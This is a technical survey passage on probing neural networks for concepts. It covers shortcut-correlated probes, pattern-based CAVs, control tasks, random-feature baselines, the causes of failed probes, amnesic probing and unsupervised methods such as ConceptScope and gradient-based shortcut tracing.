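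The effect can be large, as a layer with two units shows. Suppose the bird unit is ±3 for birds that are easy to recognise and ±1 for difficult ones, and the background unit is ±1. All the difficult birds are on matching backgrounds, and all the birds on the wrong background are easy. If a probe uses only the bird unit, the nearest examples are at a distance of 1 from its boundary. If it weights both units equally, the difficult birds are at (1 + 1)/√2 = 1.41 and the easy birds on the wrong background are at (3 − 1)/√2 = 1.41. No other direction puts the nearest examples farther from the boundary, so the best probe by this measure gives the background as much weight as the bird. A difficult waterbird on land would then score 1 − 1 = 0, which is exactly on the boundary.

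This example could occur even if all four groups were the same size, so equal numbers are not enough. Each group also needs difficult examples, such as small or partly hidden birds. Kumar and colleagues prove that when a single unit encodes the concept, their third condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Adding difficult birds on the wrong backgrounds breaks the condition, and the best probe then ignores the background. The entanglement test from the previous section can show whether this has worked.

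The same flaw affects a popular test of whether a network *uses* a concept, in which the analyst erases the probe's direction from the activations and sees whether the network's accuracy falls. In the example, this would erase the sum of the two units and leave only their difference, which is zero for every difficult bird. A network that had relied entirely on the background could no longer classify those pictures, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that it had been using the bird. In experiments on four text datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that erasure removed more of the features needed for the main task as the concept became more correlated with that task, and eventually the classifier was no better than guessing.

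### Probes trained without the concept

*Probing the Probes* measured how far correlated features can take a probe on ordinary photographs. The study used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and 148 kinds of object, such as buildings, dogs and cars. It built two probes for each:

1. Train a standard probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it.
2. Run this probe on more images without the object, and collect 50 that it wrongly labels as containing the object.
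3. Train a new probe to distinguish those 50 false positives from ordinary images without the object.
4. Test both probes on 100 new images with the object and 100 without it.

The new probe was trained without any examples of its target, but it reached an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the standard probe. Chance was 50%, so the new probe's improvement over chance was about three quarters of the standard probe's. The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often occur in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

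Some of this similarity comes from the method. The false positives were selected for scoring high along the standard probe's direction, so a probe trained on them will tend to point the same way. Some false positives may also resemble the target, as a van resembles a car, so the surroundings may not account for all of the 74%. But the pictures that most strongly activated the standard direction for "car" showed roads, vegetation and buildings as well as cars, and the probe for "building" often responded to the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because sky tends to appear there.

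The images were evenly split, 50 with a car and 50 without, but their surroundings were not balanced. Adding empty roads and cars indoors would remove the false positive in which the probe detects the scene instead of the car. Another option is to train the probe with outlines of the objects. The study trained some probes to predict which positions in the layer's grid the object covered, and their directions for "car" responded more to shiny metal and less to roads. A probe trained this way gets no credit for evidence elsewhere in the picture, but someone has to outline the object in every training image.

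### Distractors and pattern-based CAVs

Even on balanced data, the weights of an accurate probe may not point in the direction in which the concept changes the activations. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to *distractors*, signals in the layer that are unrelated to the concept. A distractor can affect the probe even if it is uncorrelated with the label.

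In the two-unit layer from the first section, only the first unit responds to the concept, but the most accurate probe also subtracts 0.8 times the second unit to cancel the noise they share. The probe's weights, (1, −0.8), point 39 degrees away from (1, 0), the direction in which the concept moves the activations. An analyst who looked at the weights might wrongly conclude that the second unit becomes less active when the concept is present.

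Pahde and colleagues therefore propose a *pattern-based CAV*, which predicts the activations from the concept label instead of the label from the activations:

*h*_pat = (1/(*N σ_t*²)) Σ (*a*(*x*) − *ā*)(*t* − *t̄*).

Here *a*(*x*) is the activation vector for input *x*, the label *t* is +1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent, *ā* and *t̄* are averages over the *N* examples, and *σ_t*² is the variance of *t*. The formula divides the covariance between the activations and the label by the label's variance. For a yes-or-no concept, the result points from the mean activation vector without the concept to the mean with it. In the two-unit layer, that direction is (1, 0).

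They compared the two kinds of CAV on data where they could add or remove the concept, for example by printing a timestamp on pictures of skin lesions or brightening X-rays of hands. They used the difference between a picture's activations with and without the concept as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16, the pattern-based CAV was closer to the true direction, but the ordinary CAV separated the examples better. The two-unit layer has the same trade-off, with an AUC of 0.88 for the ordinary probe and 0.76 for the pattern.

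An ordinary probe is therefore the right tool for measuring separability, and a pattern-based CAV is better for changing the concept or measuring a class's sensitivity to it. For those uses, the pattern keeps the analyst from attributing a distractor's effect to the concept, but it doesn't correct for correlated features. If 95% of the birds in the examples are on matching backgrounds, the difference between the means contains the full shift caused by the bird and 90% of the shift caused by the background. Consistent with this, *Probing the Probes* found that pattern-based CAVs trained on its photographs looked much like the ordinary ones.

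### Control tasks and selectivity

A flexible probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the layer already separates. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced *control tasks* to measure this. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an early language model, for 45 part-of-speech categories, such as noun and verb. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of these categories at random and used that label wherever the word occurred. Since the labels are arbitrary, a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its label. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

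| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than 20 points higher on the control task, so its high accuracy is only weak evidence about ELMo's representations. Low selectivity reveals false positives in which a probe succeeds by memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer raised selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy, but dropout, the usual way to regularise probes, did not reliably help.

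Selectivity can also reveal a difference between a trained and an untrained network that accuracy barely shows. A linear probe reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on a version with an untrained network in place of ELMo's contextual layers, but selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

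*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because the best way to solve them is pure memorisation, whereas in real language a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on parts of speech. This small gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, which contradicted the paper's other tests. The paper therefore questions whether success on random labels must come from the probe, since the representation may itself contain the information needed to assign them. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that needs less tuning. It measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, so a complicated probe that memorises the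 labels gets a worse score.

For data with a shortcut, a more useful control keeps the shortcut but removes every other link between the inputs and the labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fitted probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would work when inserted elsewhere. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control shuffled the true labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average AUC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, so they were using more than position.

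In Waterbirds, the analyst would shuffle the bird labels separately among pictures with water and pictures with land. The background still predicts 95% of the shuffled labels, so a probe that uses only the background has zero selectivity. This control removes the same false positive as group balancing and is useful when there are too few exceptions to balance the groups. However, on data with the training proportions, even a perfect probe could be only 5 points more accurate than the control, so AUC within each background is a more sensitive measure.

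### Linear readout from random features

A linear probe can also succeed because the layer is wide, even if it does not memorise. Each unit in an untrained network computes some random nonlinear function of the input, and a weighted sum of enough such functions can approximate almost any smooth property. Kutluozen and colleagues show that *d* random features are enough if

*d* ≥ *kK*²*R*²/(*εδ*).

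Here *k* is the number of properties, *K* is the largest size of a feature's value, and *R* grows with the complexity of the properties as functions of the input. The total squared error is then at most *ε* with probability at least 1 − *δ*. For example, for one property with *K* = 1 and *R* = 2, 400 random features give at least a 90% chance of a total squared error of at most 0.1. The proof writes each property as a weighted average over all possible random features. A random sample of *d* features approximates this average, and the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*d*.

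In a simulation with two hidden properties, a probe could recover both almost perfectly from an untrained network once the network had about 100 units, just as it could from a trained one. Probe accuracy alone therefore cannot distinguish a layer organised mainly around the properties from a rich mixture that happens to contain them. The paper reporting this simulation proposes three further tests.

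*Reverse predictivity* measures how much of the activations' variance a linear function of the properties can predict:

*R*²_rev = 1 − E‖*a* − *Wz* − *μ*‖² / E‖*a* − E*a*‖²,

where *z* lists the properties, *W* and *μ* are the best linear fit, and E is the average over inputs. With *r* independent properties, the score cannot exceed the share of variance in the layer's *r* largest principal components, so they also report it as a fraction of this ceiling. In the simulation, with 1,024 units, it was 0.99 for a network trained with weight decay, 0.78 for one trained without it and about 0.2 for an untrained one. An ordinary probe scored 1.000 on all three.

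*Spectral concentration* measures how well the properties account for the layer's main directions of variation. For each of the *r* largest principal components, it computes the share of variance explained by a linear function of the properties, then averages these shares with equal weight.

*Transfer to another visual style* tests whether a probe fitted on one style can predict the same properties in another. This rules out false positives in which the probe relies on details of one style. Kutluozen and colleagues drew 10,000 scenes in an underwater style and again in a Western style, with people and animals in the same positions.

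| DINOv3, 12 position properties | Pretrained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe, *R*² | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse predictivity | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Reverse predictivity as a share of its ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation with the true positions after a change of style | 0.46 | 0.10 |

Training clearly added structure, but the positions accounted for only a small part of the layer's variance. On real photographs of faces, pretrained networks similarly reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling, and untrained ones reached 7% to 11%. Transfer was less consistent across architectures. For CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, the correlation was 0.34 with pretraining and 0.31 without it. An untrained ResNet-50 transferred better than a pretrained one.

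A network can have high reverse predictivity without having learned anything. On dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes on a plain background, an untrained DINOv3 scored 0.61 and the pretrained one scored 0.09. In such pictures, position and size account for much of the variation in the pixels, and random weights preserve that variation. The result can also depend on how the researcher codes the properties. In two of six comparisons on simple image collections, changing the coding reversed which network scored higher.

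A concept can be separable even when its reverse predictivity is low. If one unit encodes bird type exactly and 99 others vary just as much for unrelated reasons, a probe will classify bird type perfectly, but reverse predictivity will be only 0.01. Used together, reverse predictivity and spectral concentration keep an analyst from mistaking a decodable concept for one of the layer's main dimensions. Neither can replace the probe as a test of whether the output layer could use the concept.

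Testing whether a probe transfers to new data is more relevant to biased training data, because a concept is essential only if it still determines the class when the data change. In Waterbirds, an analyst could fit the probe on birds against ocean and bamboo backgrounds and test it on birds against lakes and broadleaf forest, with all groups balanced in both sets. A probe that had found the bird type should keep most of its accuracy, while one that had learned how feathers look against bamboo would lose accuracy.

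## What a failed probe shows

If biased training had left a network without a concept, a probe for it would score near chance on group-balanced images, but a poor test can give the same score. The probe may have had too few examples or unclear ones, the activations may come from the wrong layer, or the concept may be present in a form that no flat boundary can separate. It makes sense to rule out these explanations in that order because the later checks depend on the earlier ones. For example, a more flexible probe can't make up for too few examples.

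### Too few informative examples

Auditors of language models sometimes take a probe's poor performance as a sign that a model does not encode gender or race. Hai and Li worked out when that inference is sound. They assume that only a share *α* of the examples carries information about the concept. In their experiments, the informative examples were sentences with a marker such as "man" or "woman". The other sentences mentioned only a "person" or an "individual" and had random labels. The theory assumes that the activations for uninformative examples form a cloud halfway between the clouds for the two groups, and that all three clouds have the same covariance.

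The AUC compares a random example from one group with a random example from the other. With probability *α*², both are informative, and their average scores lie *s* standard deviations apart. If only one is informative, the distance is *s*/2, and if neither is, the comparison is a coin toss. The best possible AUC is therefore

*α*²Φ(*s*/√2) + 2*α*(1 − *α*)Φ(*s*/(2√2)) + (1 − *α*)²/2.

Hai and Li tested this on six language models and four attributes: gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence had a marker, the AUC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations. When 30% of 300 sentences had a marker, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, just below the formula's maximum of about 0.75. The models were the same in both tests, so the drop came entirely from the probe's data.

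A low AUC can also be hard to distinguish from chance. If a probe has learned nothing, its AUC on *n* held-out examples, half from each group, varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3*n*). To detect a concept reliably, the expected AUC must exceed 0.5 by (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√(3*n*), where *z*₁ depends on the acceptable rate of false positives and *z*₂ on the power, which is the chance of detecting a real signal. For weak signals, the smallest detectable share of informative examples is

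*α*\* ≈ 2.05(*z*₁ + *z*₂)/(*s*√*n*).

For 5% false positives and 80% power, *z*₁ = 1.64 and *z*₂ = 0.84. With 100 held-out examples, the approximation gives *α*\* = 0.25 for *s* = 2 and 0.06 for *s* = 8. The value for *s* = 8 is far too low because the approximation lets the AUC rise in proportion to *s*, but a real AUC cannot exceed 1. Solving the full condition gives 0.29 for *s* = 2 and 0.16 for *s* = 8. Hai and Li note that the threshold stops depending on *s* above about 6. An analyst with 100 held-out examples therefore can't reliably detect a concept that only 10 of them show, however well the layer separates it.

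| Share of informative examples | Best AUC, *s* = 2 | Held-out examples needed, *s* = 2 | Best AUC, *s* = 8 | Held-out examples needed, *s* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.74 | 37 | 0.87 | 15 |
| 30% | 0.65 | 95 | 0.75 | 32 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 790 | 0.59 | 230 |
| 5% | 0.53 | 3,100 | 0.55 | 880 |

These numbers are a best case, since they assume the probe has found the best direction. In simulations with fitted probes, the share of informative examples had to be about 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical threshold. Cross-validation also adds noise, so Hai and Li had to multiply the standard deviation by 1.4 to keep false positives below 5%. This nearly doubles the number of examples needed.

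Only part of this theory applies to concepts other than demographic markers in text. The spread of the AUC under chance stays the same, because it depends only on the number of examples. The formula for the best AUC fits Waterbirds if the bird is too small to identify in some pictures of each type. It doesn't fit a concept such as "striped", because a striped object with its stripes hidden looks like an object without stripes rather than something halfway between. If *α* is the share of "striped" pictures in which the stripes are visible, the best AUC is ½ + *α*(Φ(*s*/√2) − ½). With 100 held-out examples, the threshold for *α* is 0.34 when *s* = 2 and 0.29 when *s* = 8.

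If every example is informative, 100 held-out examples are enough to detect a separation as small as 0.5. But a network that has lost only part of a concept may still score above chance. To rule out a partial loss, the analyst needs a narrow confidence interval for the difference between the network's score and that of a network trained on unbiased data.

### Unclear examples

A probe may score low because the concept is hard to recognise in the pictures chosen to represent it, rather than because of biased training. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that the concepts in probing datasets were often harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. Wrong labels also limit the score. If 20% of the held-out labels are wrong at random, a probe that detects the concept perfectly will score 80%.

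A probe may fail simply because the object is far away. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, studied networks that answer questions about pictures. They used a driving simulator to make sets of street scenes that differed in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present, and placed the object 5 to 50 metres away. Concepts, even simple ones such as presence, quickly became less separable as distance increased. An analyst who tested only distant pedestrians might conclude that a network had no representation of pedestrians.

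One check is to have people label the same examples, at the resolution the network receives. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well language models understand sensor recordings from industrial robots, compared models with a robotics expert who could use any tools except language models. The expert scored 0.96 on questions about what the robot was doing and 0.98 on questions about the effects of an event. The best model scored 0.71 and 0.66, so the recordings contained information that it had failed to use. The expert scored only 0.63 on questions about what would have happened in other circumstances, so a model's low score on those questions is much weaker evidence of a fault in the model.

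Another check is to run the same probe on the network trained on unbiased data. If it also fails there, the examples are a more likely cause than the bias.

### The wrong layer or the wrong average

Many image networks produce a separate activation vector for each patch of a picture. Analysts usually average these vectors before probing, which can remove a concept that the layer contains. Suppose a bicycle covers two patches, with activations *f* for the front wheel and *r* for the rear wheel, and these vectors do not depend on where the wheels are. The average is (*f* + *r*)/2 whichever way the bicycle faces, so no probe of the average can tell which direction it faces. If the analyst instead averages the left and right halves of the picture separately and joins the results, a bicycle facing left gives (*f*, *r*) and one facing right gives (*r*, *f*), which a linear probe can separate.

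Theodoridis and colleagues tried both kinds of averaging on six networks. Probes on the overall average detected whether an object was present from the middle layers of the image-processing part onwards, but found no clear direction representing which way the object faced. When they averaged the two halves separately, probes could sometimes recover such spatial concepts, especially at short distances, so in those cases the earlier failure came from the averaging.

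A ResNet-50 averages its last grid of activations before the output layer, so a probe on the average measures what the output layer can use. To find out whether the network detects the concept at all, the analyst should also probe the activations before averaging.

The last layer is not always the best one to probe. Hai and Li scanned every layer of two language models, using sentences, 30% of which had a marker. The last layer was never the best, and probing the best layer instead raised the AUC by 0.9 to 6.0 points. In five of eight cases, the best layer was the first or second. To avoid picking a layer that scored well by chance, *FactoryBench* chose the layer through cross-validation on the training examples and used the test examples only for the final score.

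A concept may also be clear in early layers and fade later. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, measured how much of each layer's variance a concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the class. They trained one network on skin-cancer photographs and another on the same photographs with a microscope-lens artefact added to 40% of the melanomas. When shown pictures with the artefact, both networks encoded it in their early layers. From four layers before the output, the first network filtered it out, while the second kept it to the end.

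The artefact was irrelevant to the first network's task, so filtering it out was harmless. A network could filter out an essential concept in the same way if a shortcut made the concept redundant during training. A high probe score in an early layer and a low one in the last layer would suggest this. Retraining only the later layers might then be enough to restore the concept.

### A nonlinear encoding

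A layer can separate a network's classes perfectly and still not separate a concept that some of them share. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a network that distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Its output layer needs a flat boundary between each pair of species, but its training doesn't require one between striped and plain animals. Suppose tigers lie at (0,0), lions at (1,0), zebras at (1,1) and cows at (0,1). The striped animals then occupy opposite corners of a square, which is the XOR arrangement from the first section.

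A *concept activation region* can describe such a concept. An analyst finds it as follows.

1. Collect equal numbers of examples with and without the concept, and record the layer's activations for each.
2. Choose a *kernel* *κ*(*h*, *h*′), a function that is large when two activation vectors are close together and small when they are far apart.
3. At any point *h*, compute the *concept density*, which is the average kernel value between *h* and the examples with the concept, minus the same average for the examples without it.
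4. Fit a support vector classifier with the same kernel. It plays the same role as the density, but needs to store only some of the examples.
5. Take the region where this classifier predicts "present" as the concept activation region, and measure its accuracy on new examples.

At the zebras' corner, the kernel exp(−2‖*h* − *h*′‖²) averages 0.51 over the striped animals and 0.14 over the plain ones, so the density is +0.37. The density is also +0.37 for tigers, and it is −0.37 for lions and cows. Its sign identifies stripes perfectly, although every linear score has an AUC of 0.5.

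Crabbé and van der Schaar report that these regions described concepts much more accurately than linear classifiers did in networks trained on handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds. They also score each class by the share of its examples that fall inside the region. This score measures how much the class and the concept overlap in the layer, but a large overlap does not mean that the network uses the concept to recognise the class.

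On small samples, a flexible probe can do worse than a linear one. Hai and Li compared linear probes with kernel classifiers and small neural networks in 72 tests on language models, each with 300 sentences. Relative to the linear probe, the median change in AUC was −0.068 for the kernel classifier and −0.015 for the neural network. The neural network improved on the linear probe by more than 0.005 in only four tests, and the kernel classifier in none. If most examples are uninformative, a nonlinear probe cannot help even in theory, because the formula for the best AUC sets an upper limit for every classifier when the formula's assumptions hold.

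Curvature is a less clear case. The abstract of Hai and Li's paper presents curved surfaces as a limit only on linear probes. In their simulations, however, the noise pushed points off the surface in all directions, and nonlinear probes recovered none of the lost accuracy. Even a classifier given the exact shape of the surface scored 0.934, while the linear probe scored 0.933.

With enough data, a strong probe may instead learn the concept itself. If a layer encodes bird type and background separately, a probe with one hidden layer can compute whether the bird is out of place, even if the network never did. The probe's success then shows only that the layer encodes bird type and background. The analyst should therefore run the same nonlinear probe on an untrained network and on the raw input, and check that it does clearly better on the trained network than on either. Hermann and Lampinen's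 nonlinear decoders did hardly any better than their linear probes, which strengthened their case that the information had been lost.

If the nonlinear probe also fails, the best explanation is that the network lacks a representation of the concept, provided that the same procedure finds the concept in a network trained on unbiased data. Even then, the result applies only to the layers, probes and examples that the analyst tried.

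### Comparing the probe with the output

The network's output on the same inputs also provides evidence. If the output changes with the bird type while the background stays fixed, the final activations must contain some information about the bird, and a probe that finds none has missed it. If the probe succeeds but the output does not change with the bird type, the concept is separable but unused. If a sound test shows neither a successful probe nor a change in output, the concept is probably absent.

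Theodoridis and colleagues made this comparison for their street scenes. They asked each network a question, such as which way a pedestrian was walking, and had it choose from a short list of answers. They call a wrong answer a *perceptual failure* if the probe cannot find the concept either, and a *cognitive failure* if the probe can. They found both kinds. No network had a clear direction representing which way an object faced, including one trained specifically for spatial reasoning and one fine-tuned for driving, so training on related tasks had not solved the problem. They tested each two-way concept at each distance on only 100 images, in most cases all from one simulated town. An accuracy of 50% on 100 images has a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 60%, so the probes could have missed weakly encoded concepts.

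The industrial study shows how much the reference network matters. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B, an open language model, robot sensor recordings as text and asked whether there was a fault and, if so, which of six types. They also fitted linear probes to activations recorded while the model processed the benchmark's original questions, and scored the probes on the same test items as the model's answers.

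| Accuracy | Fault present? | Which of six faults? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Linear probe on the trained model | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on an untrained copy | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Probe on simple statistics of the signals | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Uniform guessing | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The model answered that a fault was present in every recording, although only 38% had one. Always answering "no fault" would have scored 62%, which is a fairer baseline than 50% for the probe's 0.83. The probe still clearly beats it, so the activations contained information about faults that the model's answers did not reflect. But the untrained copy did just as well, so the activations had merely preserved a difference that was already easy to read in the signals, and the model had not learned to detect faults.

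*FactoryBench* attributes the model's poor answers about fault type to a missing representation, because a probe on the trained model did no better than one on the untrained copy. The evidence for this is thin. With only 61 test items, a score of 0.45 has a margin of error of at least 12 points, so training could have added a modest amount of information without the test detecting it. The probe on the trained model also beat chance by a wide margin, so the activations did contain information about fault type.

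The comparison also favours the probe, which was trained on labelled examples, while the model answered without any. A gap in performance may therefore partly reflect the model's lack of training on the task. This matters less for an image classifier whose output layer was trained on the same labels as the probe.

### Removing a concept to see whether the output changes

Amnesic probing tests more directly whether a network uses a concept, by removing the concept from the activations and observing how the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced it for language models in *Amnesic Probing* (2021).

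1. Fit a linear probe with weight vector *w*, and remove its direction by replacing each activation vector *h* with *h* − (*w·h*/‖*w*‖²)*w*.
2. Fit a new probe to what remains and remove its direction too, repeating until no linear probe beats chance.
3. Pass the edited activations through the rest of the network and measure how its output changes.
4. Compare this change with the effect of removing the same number of random directions, since any removal can do some damage.

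Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy in decoding a property did not predict how much removing that property affected the model's output. High probe accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the model uses the property.

The result can depend on the inputs. In the example from the first section, the score for "waterbird" gains or loses 1 for the bird and 3 for the background. If the analyst removes the bird direction, the score for a waterbird in a forest drops from −2 to −3, but the network's decision stays the same, as it does for the other three combinations. On a plain grey background that contributes nothing, the waterbird's score drops from 1 to 0, and the network can no longer classify it. The analyst should therefore record the change in scores as well as in accuracy, and include inputs on which the shortcut doesn't affect the score.

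Amnesic probing has two limits. Kumar and colleagues showed that a probe's direction may include features correlated with the concept, so removing it can damage those features too. And if the probe failed to find the concept, there is nothing useful to remove. The output could then stay unchanged either because the concept is absent or because the network still uses a nonlinear representation of it.

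The variance method of Rane and colleagues removes nothing. They trained ten networks with the microscope artefact in 0% to 90% of the melanoma pictures, and as that share increased, the artefact's measured importance at the output rose from about zero to 43%. In the network trained without the artefact, its importance in the last two layers stayed below 1%, even when the artefact was strongly correlated with melanoma in the test pictures, whereas a linear probe's score rose with that correlation. But the variance method is also linear, so it would count a strongly nonlinear concept as unexplained variance.

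### From finding to repair

Each explanation for a failed probe, or for a network that fails despite a successful one, calls for a different repair.

| Finding | Likely explanation | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The confidence interval includes both chance and the score of a network trained on unbiased data | The test was underpowered | Collect more probe examples, especially for the smallest group |
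| The probe also fails on the network trained on unbiased data, or people disagree about the labels | The examples are unclear | Correct the labels or choose clearer examples |
| The probe succeeds on an earlier layer or before averaging | Later steps discard the concept | Retrain the later layers on balanced data, or change the averaging |
| Only a nonlinear probe succeeds, and it does better than on an untrained network | The concept is present but nonlinear | Add a nonlinear output stage, or retrain the upper layers on balanced data |
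| A linear probe succeeds, but the output follows the shortcut | The concept is separable but unused | Reweight the output layer by last-layer retraining on balanced data |
| The probe succeeded on the pretrained network but fails after biased training | Training erased the concept | Return to the pretrained weights and protect some features, as in freeze then train |
| All probes fail on this network but succeed on one trained on unbiased data | The concept is absent | Add examples that contradict the shortcut and retrain, or change the training objective, for example with spectral decoupling if the shortcut leaves the margins uneven |

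## Screening for missing concepts without concept labels

A probe can test only for a concept that someone has named and labelled, so an analyst who does not know which concepts biased training may have removed must first find candidates. The training data is a natural place to start because it contains the skews that cause the problem.

### Counting concepts in each class

The simplest measure is the share of each class that shows a concept,

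*p*(*c*|*y*) = *N*(*y*, *c*)/*N*(*y*),

where *N*(*y*) is the number of images in class *y* and *N*(*y*, *c*) is the number of those that show concept *c*. Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs*, use this share to quantify dataset bias.

In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of waterbird images and 5% of landbird images have a water background. A gap this wide suggests a shortcut. A share near zero in every class means the concept is rare, and a share of about half in a single class may mean the label merges two groups.

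However, the measure can't distinguish a shortcut from an essential concept. Webbed feet would have a share near 1 for waterbirds and near 0 for landbirds, much like water. The measure also treats each concept separately. If half of a class's images show something red and half show a triangle, the analyst must also count the combinations to find out whether red and triangle always occur together.

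Counting requires knowing which images show the concept. Instead of labelling images by hand, Chorna and colleagues use CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. They give it a list of concept names, which someone still has to write, and it predicts which ones each image shows.

They also estimate a corresponding share for each layer of a trained network. They fit a logistic probe for the concept and average its predicted probabilities over the images in a class. If the share is at least 0.5 in the data but below 0.5 in the layer, they conclude that the network has not fully learned the dataset's bias. "Grassland" met this condition in one layer of a ResNet-50 trained to distinguish red foxes from kit foxes. For "forest", the layer's share was high and the dataset's was low, which they interpret as the network's own bias.

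These comparisons are weak evidence about what the layer represents. Suppose a layer encodes only the class. An ordinary logistic probe then predicts the probability *p*(*c*|*y*) for every image in class *y*, so the two shares match exactly even though the probe cannot identify which images show the concept. Chorna and colleagues also weight their probes so that images with and without the concept count equally, which raises the predictions for uncommon concepts. If a concept appears in 20% of all images and 30% of one class, such a probe on this layer would average 63% for that class, which would look like bias introduced by the network even though the layer doesn't encode the concept.

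### Concepts from a sparse autoencoder

Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, remove the need for a list by extracting concepts from CLIP's activations. CLIP represents each patch of a picture as a vector *z*, in which a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. The sparse autoencoder converts *z* into a much longer list of features *f*(*z*), for example 16 or 32 times as long, and then reconstructs *z* from that list:

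*f*(*z*) = ReLU(*W*_encᵀ*z*) and *ẑ* = *W*_decᵀ*f*(*z*).

Training minimises ‖*z* − *ẑ*‖² + *λ*‖*f*(*z*)‖₁. The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises the sum of the feature values, so the autoencoder learns to describe each patch with a few active features. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as sand. Choi and Lim trained the autoencoder on ImageNet pictures without using the class labels. A language model that accepts images then wrote a short description of each feature from the pictures that activated it most.

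They sort the features for each class into three types. *Target* concepts, such as a turtle's shell, are needed to recognise the class. *Context* concepts appear with the class without defining it, and *bias* concepts are context concepts that are especially strong in the class. To separate targets from context, they mask parts of each picture and use CLIP to measure how well the masked picture matches the class name.

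- *Necessity* is the match for the whole picture divided by the match with the concept's region hidden.
- *Sufficiency* is the match for the concept's region alone divided by the match for the whole picture.

The alignment score is the mean of the two ratios, each averaged over the pictures in the class. Suppose a picture of a turtle on a beach has a match of 0.28 with "sea turtle". If the match is 0.20 with the shell hidden and 0.25 for the shell alone, the shell's score is (1.40 + 0.89)/2 = 1.15. If the match is 0.27 with the sand hidden and 0.18 for the sand alone, the sand's score is (1.04 + 0.64)/2 = 0.84. A concept counts as a target if its score is far enough above the average for the class. Any other concept counts as a bias if its average activation in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for the class's context concepts.

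This last rule compares a concept with other concepts in the same class, but not with the same concept in other classes. Blue sky could therefore count as a bias in every class even if it were equally common in all of them and predicted no label. Comparing *p*(*c*|*y*) across classes would show that it was equally common.

Choi and Lim report that about 75% of ImageNet's pictures of leatherback turtles show a beach and only 15% are underwater. The biases nobody had annotated included necklaces on mannequins and New York City in pictures of ice rinks. They found an average of 2.45 bias concepts per class. They also tested the method on datasets with known concepts and shortcuts.

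| Test | ConceptScope | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting labelled concepts in six datasets (F1 score) | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Locating objects and scenery in pictures (area under the precision–recall curve) | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Finding the shortcut in Waterbirds and CelebA (precision in the top 10 images) | 100% | 100% |
| Finding the shortcuts in NICO++, where each class has its own typical setting (same measure) | 73–74% | 60–67% |

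The F1 score combines precision and recall. For that test, Choi and Lim used labelled training images to choose the feature that best matched each concept. The result therefore shows that a suitable feature usually exists, but not that an analyst without labels would find it among thousands. The score was 0.83 for objects, 0.57 for textures and 0.55 for emotions. They attribute the lower scores to the limits of what CLIP encodes.

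### Tracing a shortcut through the network's errors

A network trained on skewed data hasn't necessarily learned a shortcut. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) looks for shortcuts in a trained network by examining its mistakes. The method needs held-out images with class labels, but no labels for the shortcut. If a network relies on water to recognise waterbirds, adding the concept of water to its activations should correct its error on a waterbird in a forest, and removing it should correct its error on a landbird by a lake. The method has five steps.

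1. Collect the images that the network assigns to a class, cut them into patches, and record the last hidden layer's activations for each patch.
2. Use *non-negative matrix factorisation* to approximate the activations of every patch as a weighted sum of the same few concept vectors (ten for Waterbirds). Neither the weights nor the vectors can contain negative numbers.
3. For each image that the network wrongly accepts or rejects for the class, change the activations *a* by one gradient step that reduces the loss, *a*′ = *a* − *d*∇*L*. The network's weights stay fixed.
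4. Express *a* and *a*′ in terms of the concept vectors, and record which concepts the step switches on or off.
5. Score each concept by averaging two net shares: how often the step switches it on for wrongly rejected images, and how often the step switches it off for wrongly accepted ones.

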